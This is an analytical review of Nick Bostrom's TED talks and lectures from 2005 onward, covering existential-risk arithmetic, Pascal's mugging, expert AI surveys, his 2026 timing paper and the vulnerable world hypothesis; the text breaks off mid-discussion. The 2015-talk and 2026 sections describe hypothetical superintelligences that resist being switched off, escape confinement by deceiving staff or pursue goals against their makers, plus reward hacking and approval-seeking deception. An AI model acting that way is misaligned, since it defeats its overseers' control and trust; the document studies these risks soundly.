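# Nick Bostrom's TED talks and public lectures, 2005 to 2024

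## Bostrom, his institute and the early talks on human extinction

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who writes about human extinction, human enhancement and the risks of artificial intelligence. He also has a background in theoretical physics, computational neuroscience and logic. According to Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae*, he was a professor at Oxford from 2008 to 2024. He was also the founding director of the university's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre that opened in 2005 and closed on 16 April 2024.

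Bostrom spoke three times at TED, a conference that films short talks and publishes them free online. These talks presented his ideas to people who do not read philosophy journals. Independent groups also hold smaller events, called TEDx, under TED's licence. TED speakers usually get 18 minutes at most, which leaves no room for derivations or footnotes, so a fair assessment of Bostrom's claims on stage has to include the papers he wrote around the same time.

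His main talks to general and policy audiences, in order of date:

- July 2005: Bostrom (2005), in *A philosophical quest for our biggest problems*, spoke to the general audience of TEDGlobal, in Oxford.
- March 2013 (the month it was online): "The end of humanity", at TEDxOxford, an event that students ran.
- 9 July 2014: Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, addressed a conference at All Souls College, Oxford, on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.
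- March 2015: a talk on machines smarter than people, to the main TED conference in Vancouver.
- October 2015: a briefing to diplomats at the United Nations in New York.
- 2019: a conversation with Chris Anderson, the head of TED, before the TED2019 audience. TED released it in December as TED's *How civilization could destroy itself* (2019).

### Three big problems, 2005

Bostrom spoke at TEDGlobal a few months before FHI opened. TED put the video online in 2007, on 16 May according to the user-entered record in TheTVDB's *Nick Bostrom* (2025). By April 2024, Bostrom's page at TED showed 1,046,540 views, roughly 60,000 for each year online. In the talk, he named three problems as humanity's biggest: death, existential risk, and the fact that life is seldom as good as it could be. He and Rebecca Roache also published a book chapter called *Three Big Problems* (2007).

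Bostrom told the audience that about 150,000 people die each day and 56 million each year. (He had rounded the daily figure down a little, since it gives just under 55 million a year.) Ageing accounts for two thirds of these deaths, about 37 million, which is more than the population of Canada. He then counted each person as one book. Natural causes kill 52 million people a year, and by his figures the Library of Congress holds 18 million volumes, a ratio of 2.9, so he compared these deaths to three Libraries of Congress burning down every year. Deaths from ageing alone would equal about two. The comparison is less exact than the arithmetic, because the 52 million includes infants, who have had no time to fill a book, and because people pass on a good deal of what they know before they die.

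When the blog swissmiss linked to the video that September in *Nick Bostrom* (2007), the first commenter did not accept that death is a problem, complaining that Bostrom had counted only its costs and that people already live far beyond their productive years. Bostrom had partly answered this on stage by asking for longer *healthy* lives, but he did not discuss how a society without ageing would deal with crowding or the turnover of generations.

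Bostrom spent roughly two thirds of the talk on the third problem. He said that some people have had moments in creative work or in love when life was fantastic, but can hardly remember afterwards how good it was. In his view, getting rid of illness, cruelty and ignorance would not make life like that all the time, and people themselves would have to change, including their biology. This is transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, and TED billed Bostrom as a "philosopher and transhumanist".

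Bostrom told listeners who felt that such changes are unnatural that they already accept many, including clothes, caffeine, anaesthetics, and the physical rewiring of the brain that comes with learning to read. He conceded that people want some abilities, such as a better memory, partly to outdo others. He based his ethical case on the value these abilities have apart from competition, since he thought it simply better to understand more of the world. He then asked the audience to imagine a species whose brains cannot process music, baffled and irritated at a concert, and suggested that humans may be similarly unable to appreciate other goods. His last slide showed the human way of living as a small part of a much larger space of possible ways, which he wanted people to explore slowly and with restraint.

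The music example makes it plausible that there are goods humans cannot perceive, but it doesn't show how common they are or how many of the unfamiliar ways of living would be dreadful. Bostrom said that we have no reason to think the larger space lacks worthwhile lives. This is true, but it is much weaker than a reason to think we could find them.

In his TED talk, Bostrom discussed extinction in the abstract, as a risk to reduce, and did not mention artificial intelligence or any other particular cause. In *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), he had already included machine intelligence and nanotechnology among the developments that might decide whether humanity has a future.

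### Does extinction outweigh everything else?

In the talk, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either humanity's survival or its "long-term potential". He cited four studies to show that the probability is substantial. He said that the philosopher John Leslie and Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, both put the chance of humanity failing to survive this century at 50%. An author he did not name called the risk significant. In his own paper, Bostrom argued that a figure under 20% would be a mistake.

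Some of these numbers differ from the ones he later published. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives Leslie's estimate as a 30% chance of extinction over the next five centuries. If the risk is the same in each century, that is about 7% per century, a seventh of the figure in the TED talk. Rees's estimate, that the odds of surviving the century are no better than 50%, is the same in both. In the paper, Bostrom's own threshold is 25%, for existential disaster of any kind and with no time limit.

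Bostrom told the audience that everyone who had studied the question agreed the risk was substantial. That group consisted of only four authors, including Bostrom, and in the 2009 paper he acknowledged possible publication bias, since scholars who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it. Leslie's figure also relies on the Doomsday argument, which purports to show from probability theory that extinction is more likely to come soon than people suppose. Bostrom considers that argument inconclusive.

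Bostrom then estimated the value of reducing the risk of extinction by multiplying the reduction in its probability by the number of lives that extinction would cost. With six billion people alive, a reduction of one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 6 billion, or 60 million lives. This is an expected value, since the reduction gives a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving all six billion. Bostrom said the same percentage point could be worth 10³² lives if future people also count and their descendants settle the Virgo supercluster, the large group of galaxies to which the Milky Way belongs.

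Bostrom gave no working for 10³², and the nearest figure in his published work matches it only loosely. His February 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gives a lower bound of 10³⁴ years of biological human life in the part of the universe that humanity could reach. He assumed that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. That is 10¹⁸ years of life per planet, or an average of 10¹⁵ per star, and his figures for the size and density of the reachable region imply somewhat more than 10¹⁹ stars.

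One per cent of 10³⁴ is 10³², but 10³⁴ is a number of years of life, whereas the talk had just been counting lives. It also covers the whole reachable universe, of which the Virgo supercluster is a small part. At a hundred years per life, the total would be 10³² lives, so one percentage point would be worth 10³⁰. The same paper gives a much higher total of 10⁵² lives if minds can run on computers.

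These details matter little to the argument. Even without space travel, a population of one billion on Earth for a billion years would mean 10¹⁶ future lives, so a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk would be worth a hundred trillion lives. Bostrom concluded from numbers of this size that "the only thing you should focus on would be to reduce existential risk." He said that even the tiniest decrease would outweigh any other benefit.

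He then spent the rest of his time on human enhancement. The LessWrong forum post *Nick Bostrom's TED talk and setting priorities* treats this as odd, because if preventing extinction is worth 10³² lives and ordinary death kills 56 million people a year, the two do not belong on one list. If ageing is not cured this century, people in later centuries can try again, but nobody could try again after extinction. One commenter answered that survival is only worth having for the sake of a good life, so the third problem explains why the second matters. Another attributed Bostrom's choice to the talk's 18-minute length.

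The conclusion follows only if one accepts several assumptions, which Bostrom stated openly in the 2013 paper. He assumed that a life has the same value whenever someone lives it and whether or not that person already exists, and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also quoted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit saw it between the two wars, because killing the last 1% would also prevent all later human history.

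People who think that someone who never exists has lost nothing will not be persuaded by the arithmetic, however large the numbers. They can still regard extinction as a disaster because of the people it kills.

One can also accept the values but object to multiplying them by probabilities, and Bostrom himself wrote one of the best-known versions of this objection. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky devised the case in a 2007 blog post, and Bostrom turned it into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal values the contents at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. The expected return is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶, or 100 days in return for one, so Pascal hands over the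 wallet. However sceptical Pascal is, the mugger can always offer more days. Bostrom offered no solution to the problem, which involves only finite quantities, so doubts about the mathematics of infinity do not resolve it.

EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* gives a common reply to this objection, which is that the case for working on such risks does not differ in kind from the case for voting, where people accept long odds of making a difference without feeling cheated. This seems right for the danger as a whole. If the chance of extinction this century is anywhere near the 10 to 20% that Bostrom called typical of expert estimates in 2013, it is far larger than the mugger's quadrillionths. The reply is a weaker defence of his claim on stage that even the *tiniest* decrease in risk outweighs every other good, because that claim would justify paying an enormous amount per unit for a tiny decrease,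 as the mugger proposes.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour exploits that wording, or at least the reasoning behind it. His mugger meets a descendant of Pascal in a pub and claims that buying him a pint will avert a plague that would kill everyone. The descendant thinks the plague has a one in a billion chance of happening and the pint a one in a million chance of stopping it, so the chance that the pint averts a plague is 10⁻¹⁵. But the mugger has brought a printout of Bostrom's 2013 paper, which gives a figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, so the pint would save ten lives in expectation.

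A worse problem is that every errand has a tiny chance of affecting human survival, since a shopper might crash into an envoy on the way to sign a peace treaty. The descendant objects that such remote effects must cancel out, but the mugger replies that they would have to cancel exactly and sees no reason why they should. A person who treated extinction as the only thing that counts would have to choose a grocery shop by guessing how the trip might affect diplomats. This seems a good reason to reject the unlimited version of the claim, but it doesn't weaken the case for work with a realistic chance of reducing a realistic danger.

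By 2013 Bostrom had moved some way towards the modest version. He called the priority of avoiding existential catastrophe a rule of thumb "at best", and conceded in a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for the theory behind it. He was less cautious in the main text, where he gave the figure of 10⁵² lives only a 1% chance of being right and reckoned that cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would still be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives. His own numbers give 10²¹ times a billion lives, so he understated the result. It is hard to see how this argument differs from the mugger's offer to Pascal.

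The talk also made a stronger fallback argument. Bostrom said that extinction risk would still be a high priority even if one counted only people now alive. A programme that cut the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point would save 60,000 of those six billion lives in expectation, without assuming that humans ever settle other galaxies.

But it supports only "high priority". Cutting the risk of extinction by a full percentage point would save sixty million lives in expectation, about as many people as ordinarily die in thirteen months. Removing a 20% risk entirely would save 1.2 billion in expectation, as many as ageing kills in a little over thirty years. So if only people now alive count, Bostrom's first two problems are similar in size, and which deserves the next pound depends on how much each would cost to reduce. He did not estimate those costs, and the only measure he proposed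 against extinction was more study.

### "The end of humanity", 2013

Bostrom returned to extinction at TEDxOxford, where his theme was the need for more study. According to PhilVideos' *The end of humanity*, university students organised the event to bring young people together with established figures. Bostrom compared the scant academic work on existential risk with the attention scholars give to snowboarding and dung beetles, according to 33rd Square's blog report *The End of Humanity*, dated 26 March 2013.

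A similar chart, which includes *Star Trek* and zinc oxalate, appears in the paper he had published that February. The chart is easy to grasp but proves less than it seems to, because it counts papers by topic label and can miss studies of nuclear war or asteroid impacts that don't use the words "human extinction". 33rd Square also quotes Bostrom on the enormous expected value of small reductions in risk, in sentences taken from the paper's abstract. The paper is therefore the best guide to what he thought that spring.

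Bostrom's definition of existential risk in the paper is wider than the one TED viewers had heard. It covers anything that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth before its time, or that could permanently ruin most of its chances of developing well. The definition dates from his 2002 work, so the 2005 talk had simplified it. The paper adds a classification with four categories: humanity might go extinct, stagnate permanently, reach full technological power in a form that is irremediably flawed, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects.

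This definition gives the species *Homo sapiens* no special status. It could be very good for people to change themselves into something else, and permanently losing the chance to do so might itself count as an existential catastrophe. In his 2005 talk, Bostrom treated human enhancement as a separate problem and spent most of his time on it, but by 2013 he had made it part of existential risk.

He also now ranked the dangers. He argued that humanity had survived hundreds of thousands of years of asteroids, earthquakes and volcanic eruptions, so these were unlikely to wipe it out in the next hundred. Most of the risk came from human activity, and most of the largest risks came from technologies that did not yet exist, including advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and machine intelligence.

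Records of past disasters cannot give a probability for such risks. Bostrom answered that a cave is unsafe if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. This argument justifies caution but does not show which risks are the most dangerous, and he relied on judgement to order his list.

Bostrom feared that researchers would neglect some areas in favour of smaller, more convenient risks, and he listed machine superintelligence first among them, ahead of nanotechnology and totalitarianism. It was still one of several dangers in the paper, but he already spent most of his working time on it. In February 2012 he had given a lecture in Cambridge called "The intelligence stairway". According to the biography on *Professor Nick Bostrom*, a page from CSaP, the Cambridge centre that hosted the lecture, he was working on a book about machine superintelligence and the possibility of an intelligence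 explosion, a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. The book was published in 2014 as *Superintelligence*.

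## The 2015 TED talk on machines smarter than people

Bostrom gave his second TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, in Vancouver in March 2015, the year after *Superintelligence* came out. TED put the talk online on 27 April. It lasts sixteen and a half minutes, according to the timed transcript on Amara, a subtitling site. An undated copy of the talk's TED page shows 4,632,705 views, more than four times as many as the 2005 talk had by April 2024.

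In 2005, Bostrom had discussed extinction without naming a cause. In the 2015 talk, he focused on one possible cause, superintelligence, which is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Bostrom (2003) had already argued in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that such a system might become unstoppably powerful, so its designers had to give it human-friendly motivations from the start.

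### From apes to machines

To show how recent the modern world is, Bostrom said that if Earth had formed a year ago, the human species would be ten minutes old and industry two seconds old. He called technology the immediate cause of this burst of activity and looked for the ultimate cause in the brain, comparing Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 symbols, with the physicist Ed Witten. Their brains are basically the same, he said, though one is larger and perhaps wired a little differently. Only 250,000 generations separate the two from their common ancestor, too few for evolution to have added much complicated machinery. He concluded that relatively minor changes took us from broken-off branches to ballistic missiles, and that a further change in what does the thinking could have enormous consequences.

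Bostrom's own timeline counts against part of this argument. By his figures, humans have existed for 300 times as long as industry has, so the brain alone was not enough to produce industry. People also had to accumulate knowledge and pass it on, which accounts for much of the difference between Kanzi and Witten. This is less comforting than it sounds, because a machine can also learn from what people have written.

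He then compared the physics of brains and computers. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor in 2015 ran at gigahertz speeds, at least five million times faster. Nerve signals travel at 100 metres per second at most, while signals in a computer can approach the speed of light. A computer can also fill a warehouse, whereas a brain has to fit inside a skull. These figures are good evidence that biology is far below the physical limits on information processing. They don't show that a machine would think millions of times faster than a person, because the brain does much of its work in parallel, and they can't be used to predict when anyone will find the right program.

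Bostrom said that most people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Witten or Einstein far away at the other. He redrew the line to start at zero intelligence. He said many years of hard work might bring AI to the level of a mouse, and many more to that of a chimpanzee. The village idiot and Witten come after that, almost side by side, and AI would pass from one to the other in "a few moments". Machines would then do the inventing, and the resulting intelligence explosion might quickly produce technologies that humans would have taken far longer to develop, such as cures for ageing. Bostrom argued that humanity's fate would depend on what the superintelligence did, much as the fate of chimpanzees now depends on people.

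### What the machine would want

Bostrom asked his audience to think of intelligence as an optimisation process that steers the future towards a particular result. A process can be very good at this even if the result isn't worth having. In one of his examples, an AI is given the goal of making people smile. While weak, it would do useful or amusing things. Once superintelligent, it would take control of the world and put electrodes in people's facial muscles, because that is the surest way to make them smile. An AI given a hard mathematical problem might turn the planet into a computer and treat humans as a threat to the calculation. Bostrom compared setting such goals to the mistake King Midas made when he wished for everything he touched to become gold.

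Bostrom called these cartoon examples. He drew the general lesson that anyone who builds a powerful optimiser had better include everything they care about in its goal. In both AI examples, he assumed a machine that pursues a single fixed goal without limit. He offered no evidence on the empirical question of whether training real systems produces such machines.

Bostrom doubted that people could rely on an off switch to stop a superintelligent AI. Chimpanzees had good reasons to switch off humanity, he argued, but never managed it because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, as such an AI could. He also doubted that an isolated computer would contain it, since human hackers regularly get past security by exploiting bugs or deceiving staff.

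Bostrom concluded that the machine would have to be safe even after it escaped, because it shared human values. He thought it would be hopeless to write down everything people care about. Instead, the AI should use its intelligence to learn what people value, and its makers should design its goals so that it pursues those values or does what it predicts people would approve of. He called this problem value loading and was "fairly optimistic" that it could be solved. The AI's values would have to match people's in untested situations as well as in familiar ones, where checking is easy.

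Bostrom ended the talk by arguing that researchers should solve as much as they can of the control problem (how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers would want) before anyone builds a superintelligence. Building one is very hard, and building a safe one is harder still, so somebody might manage the first without the second. He conceded that some of the problem might have to wait until researchers knew the system's design. This argument depends very little on the earlier parts of the talk, since it would be unwise to start on safety at the end even if AI took thirty years to get from the level of a village idiot to Witten's.

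### The survey behind "2040 or 2050"

Bostrom told the audience that he had asked some of the world's leading AI experts when there would be an even chance of human-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group, though he added that nobody really knows. The figures come from a questionnaire that Müller and Bostrom sent to four groups in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

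| Group | Replies | Even chance of human-level AI (median year) | Superintelligence within 2 / 30 years after that (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 10% / 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 15% / 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 5% / 55% | 6% |
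| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 5% / 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 10% / 75% | 18% |

"Leading experts" describes only some of the respondents. Twenty-nine replies came from people on the list of most-cited authors, and 72 came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence that Bostrom's side had organised or hosted. People who attend such conferences tend to think general AI is a sensible goal. The median answer from the conference group was 2040, the same as for the whole sample.

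The talk also used a stricter standard than the questionnaire but kept the same date. The questionnaire asked when machines would be able to carry out "most human professions" as well as a typical human, assuming nothing seriously disrupted science. In the talk, Bostrom said "almost any job" instead, for which some respondents would presumably have given a later year.

Sceptics may have been less likely to answer the survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a veteran critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more responses, which showed no sign of bias but were far too few to rule it out. They also reprint a 2006 poll from a conference marking AI's fiftieth anniversary. Of 123 people there, 41% thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another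 41% said it would never happen. That question was stricter, but the gap between the two polls suggests that the results depend heavily on who is asked. Müller and Bostrom said that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts and had not produced well-founded predictions.

Bostrom cited the surveyed experts' dates for human-level AI but left out the finding that fits worst with his talk. The median respondent saw only a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, and the most-cited authors saw a 5% chance.

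An early summary of the talk confused the two thresholds. In *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technology, Haas (2015) wrote that Bostrom "posits we will hit ASI [artificial superintelligence] by 2040 or 2050". This turned an even chance of human-level AI into a forecast of superintelligence, which is far beyond it. Simply multiplying the survey's medians gives a chance of about 38% (0.5 × 0.75) that human-level AI arrives by 2040 and superintelligence follows within thirty years, by 2070.

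TED's blurb said only that a computer *could* be as smart as a human within this century. *What Happens When Our Computers are Smarter Than We Are* (2016), a notice on the dental trade site Aegis Dental Network, copied the blurb with a few typing errors. It therefore described the date more accurately than the Future of Life Institute had.

By November 2026, individual forecasters were giving much earlier dates. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) interviewed a prominent alignment researcher who sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted two guests who disagreed about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put the chance at around 20%, and the other guest put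 it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, the year the old survey gave for AI that can do most professions, a much lower threshold. These are the opinions of three people who chose to work on the question, so Dreyfus's complaint about who answers applies even more strongly to them.

### Objections at the time

*The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile from November 2015, observed that people who thought AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". Another leading researcher said he did not worry about hostile machines for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, thought the whole discussion was "really about religion".

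Etzioni's phrase fits the fear of a creature that turns on its maker. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on malice, since the machine that wires up people's faces is doing exactly what someone told it to do. He had also warned the TED audience against imagining AI in human terms or as something from Hollywood.

The Mars remark is a better objection, since it concerns priorities. Bostrom answered that the arrival of such machines would matter so much that some forethought is worthwhile even if they are far off. A colony on Mars would fill up slowly, giving its inhabitants plenty of time to notice, so the comparison works only if AI also approaches and passes the human level slowly. Bostrom denied that it would, though most of his survey respondents expected it to. Even so, the most-cited authors gave an average chance of 8% to existential catastrophe, a risk nobody would attribute to crowding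 on Mars. Bart Selman, a computer scientist who answered the questionnaire, called recent progress exciting and "somewhat concerning" in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*.

Lanier's charge is about motives and does not address the premises. The talk does give it some support, though, because Bostrom closed by imagining people a million years from now looking back on this century and judging that getting AI right was the one thing that really mattered.

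A year later the software developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a lecture against Bostrom's argument (Idle Words, *Superintelligence*, 2016). He opened with the physicists of 1945, who worried that an atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire and calculated a satisfactory margin of safety. They could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly simple and well understood. Bostrom had used the same history in Vancouver, comparing machine intelligence to the power of the atom, which lay dormant until 1945, and calling for a "controlled detonation". But nobody knows laws of intelligence comparable to those of nuclear physics, so nobody can calculate whether self-improvement would sustain itself or fizzle out. This is a fair objection to anyone who is confident that an intelligence explosion will happen, and it also applies to anyone who is confident that it won't.

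### How the argument looks in 2026

The sceptics of 2015 underestimated the pace of progress. Clark (2026) reported in February, in *Import AI 445*, that AIs had solved proofs at the frontier of mathematics. In September Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer and that developers must slow the improvement of their models. Someone who sells AI has a commercial reason to describe it as powerful, but much less of one to ask for a slower pace.

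AI has not advanced in the order Bostrom's line suggests, however. He expected machines to get around cluttered places as well as a mouse long before they could rival a physicist. Machines now produce research mathematics, but Erdil still lists folding laundry at roughly human speed among the things he expects robots to manage in 2027. AI reached Witten's level in some subjects before it reached the village idiot's in others. This uneven progress weakens the idea that AI will cross a single threshold all at once, and it means people can learn from systems that are brilliant at some tasks and incompetent at others. It is also a reason to worry about machines before they match humans at everything.

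An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up the making of better AI. In 2015 critics could dismiss this feedback loop as fantasy. Christiano now describes in some detail how AIs would train their successors during an intelligence explosion, and he and Erdil disagree mainly about how soon one might come. Christiano also thinks that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could develop abilities that left humans very little chance of controlling it. Bostrom took the same view of confinement, which companies have largely given up by routinely connecting their models to the internet.

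The smile example has held up well on a small scale. Developers train models partly by having people or automatic graders score their answers, and a model can learn to get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The score is supposed to indicate good work, as a smile indicates amusement, but the training produces a high score without the good work. Christiano, who invented a widely used method of training models on human feedback, expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence.

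Reward hacking is also a problem for Bostrom's own remedy. One form of value loading he accepted is a machine that does what it predicts people would approve of. But a machine that aims at approval has a reason to deceive or manipulate whoever gives it, which is the same kind of failure as in his electrode example.

Learning values has gone better. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and a current chatbot doesn't need a list of everything people care about to know that someone who wants to smile more does not want electrodes. This solves only half the problem, because the machine in the talk could know what people wanted and still pursue something else. Text much more clearly teaches a model what humans value than it makes the model care about those values. Erdil and his fellow guest accept that today's AIs mostly seem "pretty nice", but they disagree about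 how much this tells us about later systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people. Bostrom had raised the same difficulty when he called for values that hold in situations nobody has been able to check.

### When should anyone build it?

Bostrom thinks superintelligence is close. "It's all happening now," he said in an interview reported in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025). On his website in 2026, he described superintelligence as "presumably not very far off". In Vancouver he had asked people to solve the control problem in advance, but he writes on the site that the world mostly spent the years since his book "on the couch munching potato chips".

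In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom argues that for people now alive, a long wait before developing superintelligence is usually a mistake. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared human aims might cure ageing. He therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for a patient with a fatal heart condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

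In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, mortality falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If the chance of that is *x*, building superintelligence right away lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

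A second model assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than the share of people who would die that year but would have survived the launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is then a little over nine years away, when the risk of killing everyone is still about 19%.

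The basic model overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom assumes that one person in forty, or 2.5%, dies each year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 deaths a day is 62 million a year, which is under 0.8% of the world's population, because most people are not yet old. In the example above, an extra year at the point of launch would still save more than twice as many lives as would be lost by waiting. His argument that delay has victims still holds, but the correction favours longer waits than his tables show.

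In more elaborate versions, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after developers have a system capable of general intelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He summarizes the practical implication as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before full deployment. He worries that a badly designed pause could drive the work into military programmes, or let computing power accumulate until progress resumed with a dangerous jump. He most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions.

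Readers interpreted the paper very differently. Clark headed his summary with the advice that "we should go for it", although Bostrom had written that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Steven Levy's interview for *WIRED*, *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, described the paper as accepting a "small chance" of annihilation, although under its simplest model a chance of up to 97% is acceptable. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, an early admirer of *Superintelligence*, calls accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances and counts the paper as an argument for acceleration.

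The paper is compatible with some of the talk. In 2015 Bostrom had already acknowledged that parts of the control problem might have to wait for a real system, and he had never proposed giving up superintelligence. But the emphasis is very different. In the paper, he places the most valuable safety work at the end of development and is willing to hurry towards that stage.

The larger change is in whose lives he counts. In his 2005 talk, Bostrom said that extinction would be a high priority even if only people now alive mattered. Counting only those people, he now finds that they should often accept a high risk of extinction to escape ageing. He acknowledges in a note that if future generations also count, a small reduction in risk can be worth a very long delay, as he argued in 2003. One reply in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends the narrower view as one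 part of a fuller ethics, worth studying separately. Bostrom had planned to include future people in the analysis, but he said in his preface to the version he posted online that he had set this aside for later work, "which might never get done".

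## The 2019 TED conversation on inventions that could destroy civilisation

In Bostrom's third TED appearance, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, interviewed him on stage in Vancouver on 17 April 2019 about a paper due out that year in the journal *Global Policy*. A draft was already circulating, and Piper (2018), in *How technological progress is making it likelier than ever*, had reported its suggestion that humanity may have survived its own inventions through luck. TED put the 21-minute video online on 19 December, the month after the paper appeared.

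Bostrom's 2015 talk was about AI. The 2019 conversation was about invention in general, and AI was only one example, alongside synthetic biology, nanotechnology, geoengineering and swarms of mosquito-sized killer drones.

### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom asked the audience to picture human creativity as drawing balls from a large urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. People can't put a ball back, so their strategy is to hope the urn contains no black ones.

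Others had voiced the worry before. EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis* finds an early version in a speech that Bertrand Russell gave to the House of Lords in 1945, after Hiroshima. What was new was the exact statement by Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). If technological development continues, he writes, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world with three features:

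- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly disapprove of the act.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

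Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. In 2019, 15% was about 1.15 billion people, which Bostrom rounded to a billion on stage. He set this threshold far below extinction because he wanted to know what would justify drastic changes in how states govern, and he thought even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

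Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. When Anderson asked him directly, he said that there might well be several black balls in the urn, along with some golden ones that would protect against them, and that he didn't know in what order they would come out.

### Easy bombs, first strikes and a hotter planet

The simplest kind of black ball makes mass destruction easy. A nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. But nobody knew that before doing the physics, and Bostrom asked what would have happened if people could have made a bomb by baking sand in a microwave oven. He said that in any population of a million, some people would choose to destroy a city.

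"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" considers what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A ban on nuclear physics would have led expelled students to guess at the reason. No one person would have needed the power to end civilisation, because hundreds of people acting separately could each have destroyed a city. If a bomb had taken five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably have survived, but a pathogen that took the same effort and could kill billions from a single release would still count as a black ball.

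Anderson objected that if huge nuclear reactions were so easy, the Earth would never have been stable enough for life. Bostrom replied that people can easily stack ten blocks, yet nobody finds such a stack in nature. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, puts the reply more precisely. Molecules can combine in so many ways that billions of years of chance would try only a tiny fraction of them, whereas someone who understands the chemistry knows where to look. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of thinly coated magnesium. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire until one of them learned enough chemistry to start one that burned everything.

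A different black ball would give powerful states a reason to attack. During the Cold War the world spent over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons and had 70,000 warheads at the peak, but each superpower expected the other to be able to retaliate. If some invention had made missile submarines easy to find, whoever struck first might have escaped retaliation. Each side would then have had to fear that the other would strike out of fear, and a war could have started even if neither wanted one.

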